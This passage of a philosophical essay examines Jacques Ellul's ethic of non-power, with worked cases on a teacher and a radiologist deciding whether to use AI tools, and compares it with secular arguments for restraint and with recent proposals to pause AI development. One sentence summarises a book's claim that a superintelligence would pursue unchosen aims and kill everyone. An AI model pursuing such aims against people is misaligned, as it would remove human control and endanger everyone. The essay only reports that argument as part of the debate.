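Ellul's 1983 essay, "The Search for Ethics in a Technicist Society", is the best evidence that he thought non-Christians could share the ethic. In it he argues against the three usual answers without appealing to the Bible. In a passage that The Frailest Thing reprints, he says that the situation calls for "either an existential ethics or a new ontology", meaning an ethics that starts from how a person exists and chooses, or a new account of what there is. Either could come from a Christian or a non-Christian. The four features of his own proposal can also be understood without reference to God. Yet *Theology and Technique* places the essay among chapters that argue from faith, so the essay cannot prove that he thought the ethic complete without faith.

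Bernard Charbonneau (1910–1996) is a better test, because he was a real person who tried to live by most of the ethic. He was a geographer and one of the first French writers on political ecology, and he became Ellul's close friend at university in the early 1930s. Ingrand calls him an agnostic, and Charbonneau described himself as a post-Christian who believed in the life of the spirit. In 1935, long before Ellul used the term "non-power", the two friends wrote a manifesto that ended with a call for an "ascetic city". It would guarantee everyone a modest minimum, spiritual as well as material, and oppose both wealth and poverty. In the 1970s they organised resistance to the French government's plans to develop the Aquitaine coast, and Rognon credits them with saving much of it from being built over. Late in life, both men said they were united by a common thought.

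Charbonneau and Ellul disagreed about where the freedom to resist comes from. Charbonneau located it in the individual who knows he will die. He thought that someone who faces his own death sees how much determines his life, but also that something in him is not determined, and that this awareness of servitude eventually frees him. He also gave great weight to the will, writing that if people wanted freedom and justice with their whole soul, they would make them real. Ellul valued awareness just as highly and called it the first duty of a Christian intellectual. But he held that awareness of the whole situation can come only from the Holy Spirit, because an unaided mind remains caught in the systems it is trying to understand.

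Charbonneau's life counts against Ellul on this point. Charbonneau was an agnostic, yet he saw through technical society as early and as clearly as Ellul did, and Ingrand says that Ellul owed him an immense debt. Ellul, who believed in universal salvation, might readily have answered that the Spirit was at work in his friend without Charbonneau knowing it. But nobody could check that answer, and it would apply equally to every perceptive unbeliever. Ellul also complained that Christians lived like everyone else and were even the most conformist of people. If faith does not reliably free those who have it, and an agnostic can be free without it, it is hard to maintain that only believers can refuse.

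Charbonneau is an imperfect example of an unbeliever. He said the Lord's Prayer every day of his life because of a promise he had made in his youth, addressing it to what he called an unknown god, and he filled his books with references to the Bible. Ingrand warns against either denying this or making too much of it. Philosophers such as Hans Jonas, who based his argument for restraint on responsibility to future generations, offer a firmer example of secular grounds.

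An unbeliever who adopts non-power loses much of the support that Christian faith gives it. She can admire Jesus for choosing not to call on the angels, but his choice has no more authority over her than that of any other admirable person, and she has to find her own reasons for thinking it right. She can agree that people revere technique and ought to stop, but she sees this reverence as a kind of superstition, not an offence against God. Ellul also thought that a Christian receives the Spirit's guidance as a member of a church. Without a church, she must rely on her own judgement or find other people to correct it. None of this makes her refusal inconsistent. A person can keep a promise, or decline to take part in something cruel, without expecting any good to come of it.

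Without its Christian grounds, the ethic's greatest loss is hope. Charbonneau could not accept the resurrection, and he and his friend Ellul were divided over it all their lives. Ingrand nevertheless credits Ellul with keeping Charbonneau from complete despair, through a more basic hope that life in this world always wins in the end against death. Charbonneau's hope was about what happens on earth, so a ruined planet would have proved him wrong. Ellul thought people might well ruin the planet, but he did not think his hope depended on their stopping in time.

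## Deciding what to refuse and carrying it out

A person who accepts non-power, with or without its Christian grounds, still has to decide what to refuse, and Ellul gave her little help. He wanted Christians to have their own way of life, which he called revolutionary. But Rognon explained in his 2017 lecture that Ellul avoided describing it because he feared people would turn a description into a set of rules. Ellul thought each Christian had to invent it through prayer and reflection on the Bible.

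She cannot rely on a general rule against technology either, since Ellul did not ask anyone to live without technique. HET-PRO (2024), a Swiss school of theology, quotes an Ellul specialist who describes non-power as the ability to discern and choose what we want from among all the things we can do. Someone who rejects every new device has stopped making that choice, as has someone who buys every one.

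Ellul's way of reading the Bible suggests a possible alternative to rules. According to Rognon, he treated it as a book of questions, not of recipes or even answers. Readers bring their own questions, and God puts new ones to them, such as "What have you done with your brother?", which they have to answer with their lives as well as in words. An unbeliever can still ask herself that question without thinking that it comes from God.

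### Everyday proposals

Driving more slowly is the easiest of Rognon's everyday examples to try. On a French motorway, a driver who keeps to 110 kilometres an hour where the limit is 130 takes about eight minutes longer to cover 100 kilometres. She needs nobody's permission, bears nearly all the inconvenience herself, and can do it again tomorrow. If losing eight minutes makes her angry, she may also learn that she is more attached to speed than she thought.

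An employee who refuses to compete with her colleagues for promotion can still do her job well, but she will probably earn less, which will affect her family. A teacher can have her pupils solve problems together, but she cannot abolish prizes and rankings if the school insists on them. Perhaps this is why Ellul wanted institutions to practise non-power too.

Rognon also wants people not to pursue technical innovations whose effects are uncertain. This applies more to researchers, companies and investors than to drivers or parents. Taken literally, it would stop almost all new work, because nobody knows every effect of an invention in advance. A clear verdict is even rarer if, as Ellul argued, every technique has good and harmful effects that people cannot separate. The proposal becomes usable if people treat uncertainty as a matter of degree and hold back when the worst effect they can reasonably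 foresee would be grave and hard to undo.

In an essay on the ecological crisis, *Frente a crise ecológica, o desafio do não-poder*, Rognon (2025) adds that people should re-examine their needs before they look for innovations to meet them. Ferraz finds a basis for this in Ellul's reading of the first temptation in the desert, where Jesus did not accept even real hunger as a justification for using his power. Ellul thought that modern society also keeps inventing needs, and that people soon cannot tell these from natural ones. In 1983 he compared society to a car whose driver ignores a passenger's request to slow down and stops only by hitting a wall.

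The sabbath is the most practical of the biblical limits that Ferraz discusses. For one day, people suspend their work and their techniques and let the land and the animals rest. They can leave a telephone in a drawer until the next morning without deciding whether it is good or bad. Such an interruption also lets people find out what they do not miss. Ferraz makes a similar point about the Covid-19 pandemic, when the French sociologist Bruno Latour asked people to consider which of their suspended activities they would rather not resume.

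### A procedure in five questions

Neither Ellul nor Rognon turned these proposals into a procedure. The following one is a reconstruction from what they wrote, for someone who is considering whether to refuse a particular technique:

1. Can I really do this?
2. Does it serve life and love, or does it only give me more power?
3. What do people know about its effects?
4. Who bears the cost if I refuse?
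5. Would I keep to the refusal if it changed nothing?

The question about ability follows from the definition of non-power, and the test of life and love comes from Rognon's account of the miracles. In his essay on the ecological crisis, Rognon adds that people should not do something merely because they can, so they need some other reason for using a technique. They should be able to give that reason to somebody the technique affects, because almost anyone can think of a reason that satisfies themselves.

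Ferraz reports that Ellul thought technique frees people from one thing and deprives them of another, and that the loss is usually spiritual and therefore easy to overlook. Ferraz also reports Ellul's view that more of a good thing can eventually produce the opposite of what people wanted, as when too much medication causes new illnesses. Someone judging a technique's effects therefore has reason to ask what it takes away and how much of it they intend to use.

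The everyday examples give less support to the question about who loses by a refusal, since the refuser mostly bears the loss herself. But Ellul described human beings as managers of the creation on someone else's behalf, who must answer for how they manage it. He said that people without biblical faith could think of themselves as answerable to the rest of humanity or to their descendants. A manager who is free to give up her own bonus still has no right to give away what belongs to the people she works for.

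Ellul's stricter standard is that non-power should be "for nothing". A person can apply it by asking whether she would still refuse if her refusal changed nothing. In a passage of *Theology and Technique* that Rognon quotes, Ellul regrets that people no longer think it is worth telling others that something is inefficient but "good, just and true". Someone who could say this about her refusal has a reason to continue even when it achieves nothing.

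Ellul might have objected to the whole procedure, since he thought that particular choices counted for little and called for a global change in habits or values. Asking five questions about one piece of software would be the case-by-case ethics he rejected if anyone expected the questions to redirect technical progress. But people change their habits only through particular acts, and a person who regularly asks whether to use something gets used to the idea that she has a choice. Rognon observes that people in a technical society mostly choose between one technical object and another. They seldom consider doing without either and living just as well.

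### A teacher with 120 essays

Suppose a secondary-school teacher has 120 essays to mark. At 15 minutes each, they would take her 30 hours. If an AI system drafted a grade and comments for her to check, each essay would take 3 minutes and the whole set 6 hours, saving her 24 hours.

She can use the system if the school permits it and she may lawfully upload her pupils' work. Before refusing it, she should check that she has time to mark the essays herself. If she has only 20 hours before they are due back, she cannot spend 15 minutes on each. She could spend 10 minutes on each, or mark 80 at her usual pace and return the other 40 late.

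Whether the system serves life and love depends largely on how the 24 hours are used. Divided among 120 pupils, they come to 12 minutes each, which is long enough for a useful conversation about an essay. If she would hold those conversations, she has a strong reason to use the system. But the school may notice that someone who marks an essay in 3 minutes can mark 600 in 30 hours, and give her more classes. She would then have the same workload and know her pupils less well. She may not be able to prevent this, so she should find out what the school intends before she decides.

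She can test some of the effects herself by marking ten essays in her usual way, which takes two and a half hours, and comparing her marking with what the system produces for the same ten. This will show her whether its grades are close to hers and its comments sensible, but not what she loses by reading less. A 1,000-word essay takes four minutes to read once at a normal speed of about 250 words a minute, so three minutes is enough to check a grade but not to read the essay. Over a year she might miss that one boy has started to argue well, or that a girl who used to write freely has become cautious. The pupils also lose something if they work for a week on an essay that nobody reads.

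If she refuses, she carries most of the burden, but others carry some of it too. Her own children see less of her for a fortnight. Her pupils may not get their essays back until they have written the next one, when her comments are much less useful. If she keeps to her principles by passing half the pile to a trainee, the trainee has to do the extra work.

Finally, she should imagine that the refusal changes nothing. Her colleagues all use the system, the head teacher does not care, and her pupils get the same examination results as everyone else's. If she would then give up, her refusal was a test of whether her own marking improves results. That is sensible, but it is not non-power by Ellul's stricter standard. She would continue if she thinks that anyone who writes for a reader deserves one.

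Her best course is probably to follow Rognon's advice to re-examine needs and ask why there are 120 essays, rather than use the system as intended or carry on as before. If she sets half as many, she can read each for 15 minutes and finish in 15 hours. She might still use software to find spelling mistakes, which takes little away from anyone. But she has a good case for refusing to let a system read her pupils' work in her place, as long as she can return it in time to be useful.

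### A doctor and a diagnostic aid

A doctor who considers refusing a diagnostic aid is in a different position, because her patients will bear most of the consequences. Suppose a radiologist's hospital offers her an AI system that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. She dislikes how medicine turns patients into images and would like to rely on her own eyes.

The evidence suggests that this doctor would find more cancers with the AI aid than without it. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 on a Swedish trial in which about 80,000 women had breast screening. Radiologists working with an AI system found 244 cancers in half of the women, while radiologists reading scans in the standard way found 203 in the other half. The difference is about one cancer for every thousand women. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and the result may not hold for every system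 or hospital. Still, if this doctor reads scans for 5,000 women a year, she could miss about five cancers a year by refusing the aid, and the harm would fall on women who had never heard of the principle behind her refusal.

Here the doctor should set aside her wish to refuse the aid, because her patients would bear the harm. She could give up her own time or income for the sake of non-power, but she has no right to give up a patient's chance of early treatment. The aid also serves life in the plainest sense. If a patient declines it for herself after an honest explanation, the doctor should respect her refusal.

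The doctor may still have good reason to refuse part of what the system makes possible. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they still did without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from about 28 per cent to 22 per cent. The study compared the periods before and after AI was introduced, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. But if the doctors did become less skilled, they lost some of their ability to work without the system, and a doctor who can't work without it is no longer free to refuse it.

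HET-PRO's specialist gives a larger example of the same danger, calling society a giant with feet of clay because a general power cut could catch it unprepared and leave it powerless. The radiologist can guard against this danger by reading each scan herself before she looks at the system's marks. This takes a few minutes of her own time, but it preserves her skill and her patients still benefit from the aid. If the hospital doubles her list because the aid saves time, she could also refuse the extra scans, although she would have to ask who else was waiting for one. Reading first and limiting her list are better refusals than giving up the aid, and they would probably cause more argument with her managers.

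### People who decline generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, is now the technique that ordinary people most often discuss refusing. Surveys mainly count users, so they are a weaker measure of refusal than they seem. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,123 American adults in early 2025 whether they had ever used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, 34 per cent said yes. The rest were not all refusers, since about a fifth of all adults had heard nothing about ChatGPT and so had made no decision about it. The question also missed some refusers, because it asked about any past use. A woman who tried the chatbot once and gave it up because she disliked what it did to her writing would count as a user.

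In October 2024, Pew surveyed 5,273 American workers and asked those who did not use chatbots at work why not. The most common reason was that they had no use for them in their job. They may be right, but declining a tool that would not help them is not non-power. To find non-power, researchers would have to ask people whether they could use the system, whether they had decided not to, and whether they would keep to that decision if the system did the job well.

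Public refusals are more informative because the people who make them usually explain their reasons. In 2025 Melanie Dusseau and Miriam Reynoldson, who both teach in higher education, published an open letter from educators who refuse to adopt generative AI. Hundreds signed it, pledging among other things not to use such systems to mark students' work, comment on it, or design any part of their courses. This is close to non-power, since most of them could easily have used the systems and many worked for institutions that encouraged it. We can't tell from the letter how many would keep the pledge when they had a large pile of essays to mark.

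That same summer, more than seventy writers signed an open letter in the online magazine *Literary Hub* asking publishers to promise never to release books created by machines. They also objected that companies had trained AI systems on authors' work without consent or payment. These demands may be fair, but they concern what publishers and AI companies do. A novelist can sign the letter without saying how she will write her next book. If she objects only to not being paid, payment would remove her objection, so a refusal on that ground is conditional restraint.

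The film director Guillermo del Toro was less conditional. When an NPR interviewer raised the subject of AI in October 2025, he said that he had recently answered a question about it with "I'd rather die" and that he hoped to remain uninterested in it for the rest of his life. He plainly could use it, and he did not say he was waiting for it to improve. But he was 61 and famous, and refusing was unlikely to lose him work. A young illustrator whose clients expect ten sketches by the evening gives up much more by refusing, and few people will hear of it.

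### Four ways refusal goes wrong

The most tempting mistake is to turn one's own refusal into a rule for others. Ellul rejects this, because he holds that no Christian may judge another's choice. A refuser is probably making this mistake if she spends more time on her colleagues' choices than on her own, or feels that a colleague who uses AI has wronged her. Institutions still need common policies, and a school may properly decide together how its teachers will mark. A teacher who argues for such a policy should give reasons that concern the pupils, because her own refusal gives her no authority over the rest of the staff.

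Refusal can also become a mark of status. Rognon warns against what he calls the conformism of non-conformism, in which people oppose something because everyone they admire opposes it. He says the true opposite of conformism is discernment, which may lead someone to do what her neighbours do. A refuser has this problem if she chooses visible refusals and neglects equally good hidden ones. She can ask whether she would still refuse if nobody found out. Announcing a refusal does not prove bad motives, however. The credits of *Pluribus*, Vince Gilligan's television series launched in November 2025, include a statement that humans made the show. Some viewers want to know that, although it is also good advertising.

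A third failure is to shift the extra work to someone weaker. A professor may refuse transcription software on principle and then have his assistant spend her weekend typing up the interviews by hand. A husband who never washes the dishes does the same when he decides that the family can manage without a dishwasher. The sign of this failure is that the refuser's own workload stays the same while someone else's grows. He can correct this by doing the extra work himself, and if he is unwilling to, he should buy the machine.

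Finally, refusal can become a private comfort. A man deletes a chatbot from his phone, feels that he has dealt with AI, and takes no interest in how it affects other people. He may even pass the test of continuing to refuse when refusal changes nothing, because he never wanted it to change anything. But Ellul's "for nothing" describes a love and a service, and both are for other people. The sign of this failure is that the refusal has never caused him difficulty or led him to help anyone. Ellul expected non-power to bring conflict, and in a shared workplace or family it usually will.

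Constant campaigning is not the remedy. Rognon explains that Ellul wanted Christians to take part in public life only after Christ had given them some inner distance from it, which he called *dégagement*. Without that distance, they rush into activity without discernment, seek results whatever the consequences and imagine they can save the planet by themselves. A woman who checks every advertisement and email for signs of AI is in a similar state, since she gives AI more attention than many of its users do. She might do better to stop checking for one day each week and spend the time with her neighbours.

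## Whether an ethic that renounces success can succeed

A person who meets Ellul's stricter standard would keep refusing even if her refusal changed nothing. Yet Ellul also thought that non-power might change a great deal. In a passage of *Theology and Technique* that Rognon quotes, Ellul concedes that non-power is inefficient and argues that, for this reason, it alone offers a real criticism of the technical system. In *What I Believe* he says that only non-power has a chance to save the world.

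These statements do not flatly contradict each other. For Ellul, an efficient method is one that people choose because it gets the best result, but an action can have large effects even if nobody chose it for that reason. He also promised only a chance that non-power would work. But a reader who believes him and wants to save the world now has an excellent reason to practise non-power, since it is the one course that might work. If she adopts it for that reason, she treats it as a means to a result, which is what Ellul criticised non-violent movements for doing.

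His claim about criticism rests on the argument that people who run a technical society can take over any method that works, whoever invented it. If the opponents of a polluting factory design a cleaner process, the owners can install it and double their output. In his 2017 lecture, Rognon adds to Gabor's law a second one, which he calls Larsen's law: people will always solve the problems technique causes by technical means, which will cause new problems. On this view, opponents who offer a more efficient remedy add to the technique they oppose, but someone who calls an action right even though it is inefficient has rejected efficiency as the standard.

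This is a good reason not to base a criticism of technique on efficiency, but it does not mean that the critic's conduct has to be inefficient. A woman who cycles to work because she likes to see the river may also get there before the drivers. So Ellul was right if he meant that the case for non-power does not rest on efficiency, but wrong if he meant that non-power cannot work. Only the first meaning fits what he says in *What I Believe*.

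### A refusal that is right whatever follows

Perhaps Ellul thought that non-power is right regardless of its results, and that saving the world would be a welcome extra. A witness who refuses to lie for her employer is still right to refuse, even if the court believes the employer's other witnesses. This reading explains Ellul's phrase "for nothing", and his earlier work supports it. In *Presence in the Modern World* (1948), he argues that means have crowded out ends in modern life. According to *Ellul on God's Unified Means and End* (2024), he refused to recommend particular actions to Christians in that book because doing so would be "opposing one technique to others". He thought that the means and the end are the same in God's work, so a Christian who wants peace should begin by being peaceful.

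Ellul took the same attitude to anarchism. *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (Autonomies, 2023) quotes him as saying, forty years later, that the struggle for an anarchist society is essential and that such a society is impossible. He added that anarchy first implies conscientious objection. A conscientious objector can fully follow his conscience on the day his call-up papers arrive, even if the war lasts another five years.

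But Ellul cannot have been indifferent to all results. He told people to hold back when they could not foresee an action's wider effects, and that advice makes sense only if the effects matter. The reading works better if it is narrowed so that a person who refuses must consider how her refusal affects the people it touches, such as a patient or a pupil, but need not ask whether it alters the course of technique. This protects her from despair while still requiring her to care about those people. However, it does not explain his remark about saving the world, because someone who thinks the larger result irrelevant has no reason to mention it.

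### Effects that people cannot aim at

Some good things can come about only as side effects of actions that people take for other ends, because trying to produce them gets in the way. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster called them states that are essentially by-products. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep keeps herself awake, and a man who tries to behave spontaneously is already not spontaneous. Indirect methods sometimes work. The insomniac can take a sleeping pill, but there is no equivalent for spontaneity.

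If the benefits of non-power are of this kind, Ellul's two claims are compatible. Non-power could save the world, but only if people practised it for some other reason. This is plausible for a few of the benefits. A man who looks for the most effective way to stop calculating is still calculating. A company that gives up an advantage to seem trustworthy will lose its rivals' trust when they learn why.

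Elster also warned against valuing an activity mainly for its by-products. Alexis de Tocqueville had praised jury service because it educates the jurors. Elster replied that it can educate them only if they believe they are doing something important besides educating themselves, such as reaching the right verdict. Non-power therefore needs an aim of its own, and Ellul supplies one by describing it as a love and a service. The teacher who reads her pupils' essays herself is trying to understand what they wrote. If she also becomes less attached to efficiency, it is because her attention was on the essays.

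A person who renounces success can know that success may follow as a by-product without spoiling that effect, just as an insomniac can know that novels send her to sleep and still enjoy them. The by-product becomes a problem when it is offered as a reason to join, which Ellul's own wording comes close to doing. A campaign that promised to save the world by renouncing success would attract people who still want success, or give those suited to the ethic the wrong reason to adopt it.

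The larger difficulty is that many parts of saving the world are not by-products in Elster's sense. A forest survives whether loggers spare it out of love or for a subsidy. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They aimed at a result, used law and chemistry to get it, and the ozone layer is recovering. Ellul could have pointed out that some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those too. This is an example of Larsen's law, but people still stopped the damage they set out to stop. Elster's idea supports Ellul's case only if what most needs saving is people's freedom from the habit of calculation.

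### Withdrawing belief

Unlike the other readings, Ellul's account of the sacred explains how refusal might weaken technique. If people obey technique because they revere it and think its growth inevitable, then its power over them depends partly on those beliefs. An engineer who believes Gabor's law has less reason to believe it each time she meets somebody who could have built a device and did not. Rognon describes the purpose of the Christian ethic as "de-fating" history, or freeing it from supposed inevitabilities. In 2017 he claimed that Christians who followed Ellul's path would have a considerable impact, even without setting themselves up as prophets.

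This reading also explains why the refusal must not appeal to efficiency. Defeating one technique by being more efficient confirms the general belief that efficiency decides such matters. A person who says her choice is slower and she does not mind gives others a small reason to doubt that belief.

The effect of losing faith in technique depends on how much of the system rests on belief. A haulier who thinks lorry-tracking software is a ridiculous idol will probably still buy it if his competitors use it to cut their prices, because he has drivers to pay. Many people dislike their phones but carry them everywhere. Reverence may have helped to establish these techniques, but dependence and competition can keep them in use after the reverence has gone. Loss of faith could matter a good deal where people adopt something mainly because they think it is the future.

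Ellul's ethic is also hard to reconcile with his criticism of others. In the last chapter of *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) ridiculed the philosopher Henri Bergson and the Catholic writer Emmanuel Mounier for thinking that people could regain control of their technical means through "an additional quantity of soul". He called this idealism and said it bore no relation to reality. He might have replied that they wanted to control the means, whereas he wanted people to leave some of them unused. But a change in what people revere is surely a change of soul, and if it can weaken technique, Ellul was too hard on Bergson.

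### Leaving the outcome to God

For a Christian, an action can be inefficient and still help to save the world, because God does the saving. Ellul believed that Christ had already defeated the powers that enslave people, through a death that looked like failure to onlookers. On this reading, a refuser does what God asks and leaves the result to him without calculating it. She can speak of a chance of success without being able to say how it would come about.

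However, Ellul did not think that God would step in whenever people made a mess of things. His *A God Incognito*, an extract from the same book in which he says that non-power might save the world, describes a God who hides in the poor, in suffering and in fragility. This God is absent from domination and high technology, and respects people enough to let them choose their own destiny once he has warned them. According to *Desert, Wilderness, Wasteland, and Word* (2024), Ellul held that God's rest on the seventh day of creation lasts through all of history, during which people are free to love and to lie. *Temporalité et transcendance dans la pensée de Jacques Ellul* (Gervais, 2012) finds that Ellul denied both that history moves towards a built-in goal and that people are all-powerful within it.

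So God has left much of the outcome to people, and a Christian cannot refuse a machine and then expect God to do the rest. A more careful claim would be that people who give up power put themselves where God can be present to them, though nobody can say what would follow.

Ellul believed that God will finally save everyone. If he was right, the world's ultimate salvation does not depend on whether anyone practises non-power. The salvation that remains uncertain must then be the survival of a free and habitable world within history, which an unbeliever can also care about.

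The most convincing way to reconcile the two claims is to treat one as the refuser's reason and the other as an observer's explanation. The refuser acts as she does because she thinks it right. An observer may notice that people who refuse for this reason weaken the belief that technique is inevitable, in a way that people who refuse for advantage do not. Both can be correct, as long as she does not adopt the observer's explanation as her motive. Ellul's word "only" is harder to defend, because governments protected the ozone layer without practising non-power by his standard.

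### Whether autonomy leaves room for refusal

A second difficulty comes from Ellul's sociology. If technique is autonomous, moral refusal seems either impossible, because technique has already formed the people who would refuse, or futile, because it has no effect. If people can refuse and their refusals do have an effect, then morality decides part of technique's course, and technique seems not to be autonomous. Ellul stated the claim of autonomy most strongly at the start of his last chapter, where he wrote that it is "vanity to pretend" that anyone can check or guide the technical world.

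People can be free to refuse technique even if their refusal changes nothing, just as a swimmer can climb out of a river without affecting the current. Ellul contradicts himself only when he says that refusal might save the world, because that would require technique to change if enough people refused it.

In his January 1964 foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul tries to answer the charge of fatalism. He says that everything will happen as he describes if each of us "abdicates his responsibilities with regard to values" and lives only for adaptation and success. His forecast is a probability, and he names three events that could upset it. A general war could destroy technological society. God could intervene. Or a growing number of people could become fully aware of the threat and decide to assert their freedom. He compares himself to a doctor who predicts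 the course of a disease while knowing that the patient may react unexpectedly.

Ellul had a biblical model for this kind of prediction. He subtitled a later book on faith "forty days more", from Jonah's warning to the city of Nineveh. The warning leads the people to repent, and God spares the city, so the prediction serves its purpose without coming true. Ellul also said, with Marx in mind, that people do nothing while they expect a problem to solve itself, and start looking for a way out when the situation seems hopeless. Matlack cites Katherine Temple's interpretation that Ellul pushed his picture to its logical extreme so that readers would see where their present desires were leading.

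This reply removes the contradiction by weakening the claim that technique is autonomous. Technique then follows its own logic only as long as people go along with it, much as a rumour spreads by itself until enough people stop repeating it. That is still a serious claim, because people go along easily and find it hard to stop. But the sentence about vanity now needs a condition that the last chapter neither states nor suggests.

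Ellul also says in the foreword that an individual's acts do not "here and now" have any influence on social mechanisms, and a little later that individual decisions might modify the course of society. He insists in the same pages that social reality is not the sum of individual actions, so he cannot reconcile these remarks just by supposing that many refusals have an effect where one has almost none. He needs to explain how a growing number of determined individuals could ever upset social reality, and he does not. Matlack observes that Ellul's later essays on non-power are just as unclear about how the ethic would take effect.

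The reply also makes the forecast hard to refute. Ellul is right if technique keeps growing, and also if people stop it, because then they have not abdicated. An early critic had complained that nobody could falsify the book's thesis because it was largely true by definition. A fairer test would take only cases where many people tried to limit a technique and measure how often they failed.

### Freedom from outside the system

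Ellul's other reply is that the freedom to refuse comes from God, who frees people from technique's hold. According to Matlack, Ellul argued in "On Dialectic" (1981) that a system that includes every human activity can have an opposite only outside itself. Since everything human is inside the system, Ellul concluded that its opposite must be the transcendent God.

For someone who shares his faith, this explains how a refusal is possible but not how it would have any effect, so even a believer still needs the conditional forecast. For someone who does not share his faith, the argument is closer to a threat, because if technique embraces everything and there is no God, she has no way out.

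She has good reason to doubt the first premise. In Matlack's summary, critics reply that the total system is a product of Ellul's method, and that people assert their freedom from technology whenever they take part in the arts, play sport or go out into nature. Ellul would have disputed these examples, since he thought jazz soothed people's servitude and professional sport was mere technical skill. But if anything people enjoy can count as technique, the word no longer means much. Matlack's own, more modest answer to the critics is that people have fewer opportunities to push back as digital technologies reshape friendship, learning and leisure. That may well be true, but a person can still use the remaining opportunities without help from outside the world.

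Matlack also finds a kind of freedom inside technical work that Ellul seems to have missed. A mechanic masters an engine by caring for it properly and submitting to its physical requirements, and she may end up freer than the driver who only presses the pedal. Her work teaches her what the machine is for and which repairs are a waste of money, so she is well placed to decide what to leave undone.

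The foreword gives an unbeliever more than "On Dialectic" does. In it, Ellul lists people's assertion of their freedom separately from God's intervention, as though either could happen without the other. He also describes freedom without mentioning grace, as a victory over necessity that people have to keep winning, starting by becoming aware of what determines them. When he asks how people can go beyond technological necessity, he answers, "I do not yet know." He still tells each reader to look for ways of resisting it at work, at home and in social life, and does not say that they must believe in God first.

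John Wilkinson, who translated the book, predicted that many readers would accept Ellul's diagnosis and reject his Christian therapy. They can do so consistently if they take autonomy as a strong tendency that people usually go along with. But they then lose one of Ellul's main arguments against alternatives such as committees, laws and treaties, which he thought must fail because technique had formed everyone who would run them. If a teacher or a mechanic can stay independent enough to refuse technique, some legislators can presumably stay independent enough to write a law limiting it.

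## How non-power compares with proposals to pause or limit AI

Many people who want to restrain technology do not share Ellul's faith or his doubts about lawmakers. Hans Jonas and Bill Joy made two of the best-known secular cases for restraint, long before commercial chatbots. Like Ellul, both wanted people to leave some things undone, but their reasons differed from his. Most campaigners who now want to slow AI argue more like Jonas and Joy than like Ellul.

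### Two earlier arguments for restraint

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught for many years in New York, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. He thought older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, whereas modern technology also affects distant places and unborn generations. He proposed a new duty to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

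Because nobody can be sure what a technology will do over a century, Jonas argued for giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones. He reasoned that evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive its mistakes, whereas engineers take large steps and may not get a second try. He also thought that technical projects gather momentum, so people who were free to start one may not be free to stop it. Finally, he held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, however large the benefit. Suppose an inventor believes her device has a 95 per cent chance of ending all disease and a 5 per cent chance of ending human life. She might calculate that the average benefit justifies using it. Jonas would forbid it because she would be risking other people's lives.

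The rule helps less when holding back is dangerous too. If an epidemic were about to kill everyone and only the device could stop it, the forecasts for using the device and for holding back would both be bad. Jonas allowed that people might take an extreme risk to avert an extreme evil, but he thought that most technical ventures aim to improve life rather than rescue it.

Jonas described three levels of power. People first gained power over nature. They then lost control of that power and it began to drive them, which is close to what Ellul meant by autonomy. They now need power over their own power, so that they can limit it. Jonas thought this third power had to come from society as a whole, and he even wondered whether an authoritarian government might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy. Ellul would have asked who would hold this power and why people would not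 lose control of it too. The two men also differ over when restraint ends. Jonas would let an inventor build her device once the danger to humanity had gone, while Ellul would still want her to have a better reason than being able to build it.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group could misuse the technologies without rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He quoted Henry David Thoreau's remark that people are rich in proportion to what they can afford to let alone, which could also serve as a motto for non-power.

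Joy cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, without waiting for other countries, and an international ban followed in 1972. The United States could have kept the weapons and chose not to, so it met both conditions for non-power. But Nixon's advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, and Ellul's stricter standard would exclude a refusal that gives up so little. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. When defectors revealed this around 1990, the United States did not restart its own. So a state can keep to a refusal after it learns that a rival has cheated, at least if it has little need for what it gave up.

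### Five proposals about AI

A pause proposal is any proposal to stop or slow some part of AI development, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Five questions help compare such a proposal with non-power: why people should hold back, for how long, who has to act, whether the restraint holds if rivals continue, and whether it ends once someone shows that the technology is safe.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the first widely read proposal in March 2023. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he registered his own AI company.

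In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly every mental task, until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of religious leaders, politicians from left and right, and five Nobel laureates.

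A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems by training them and do not understand the result, so a superintelligence would have aims that nobody chose and would kill everyone pursuing them. They want a treaty that stops work on superintelligence everywhere.

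In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

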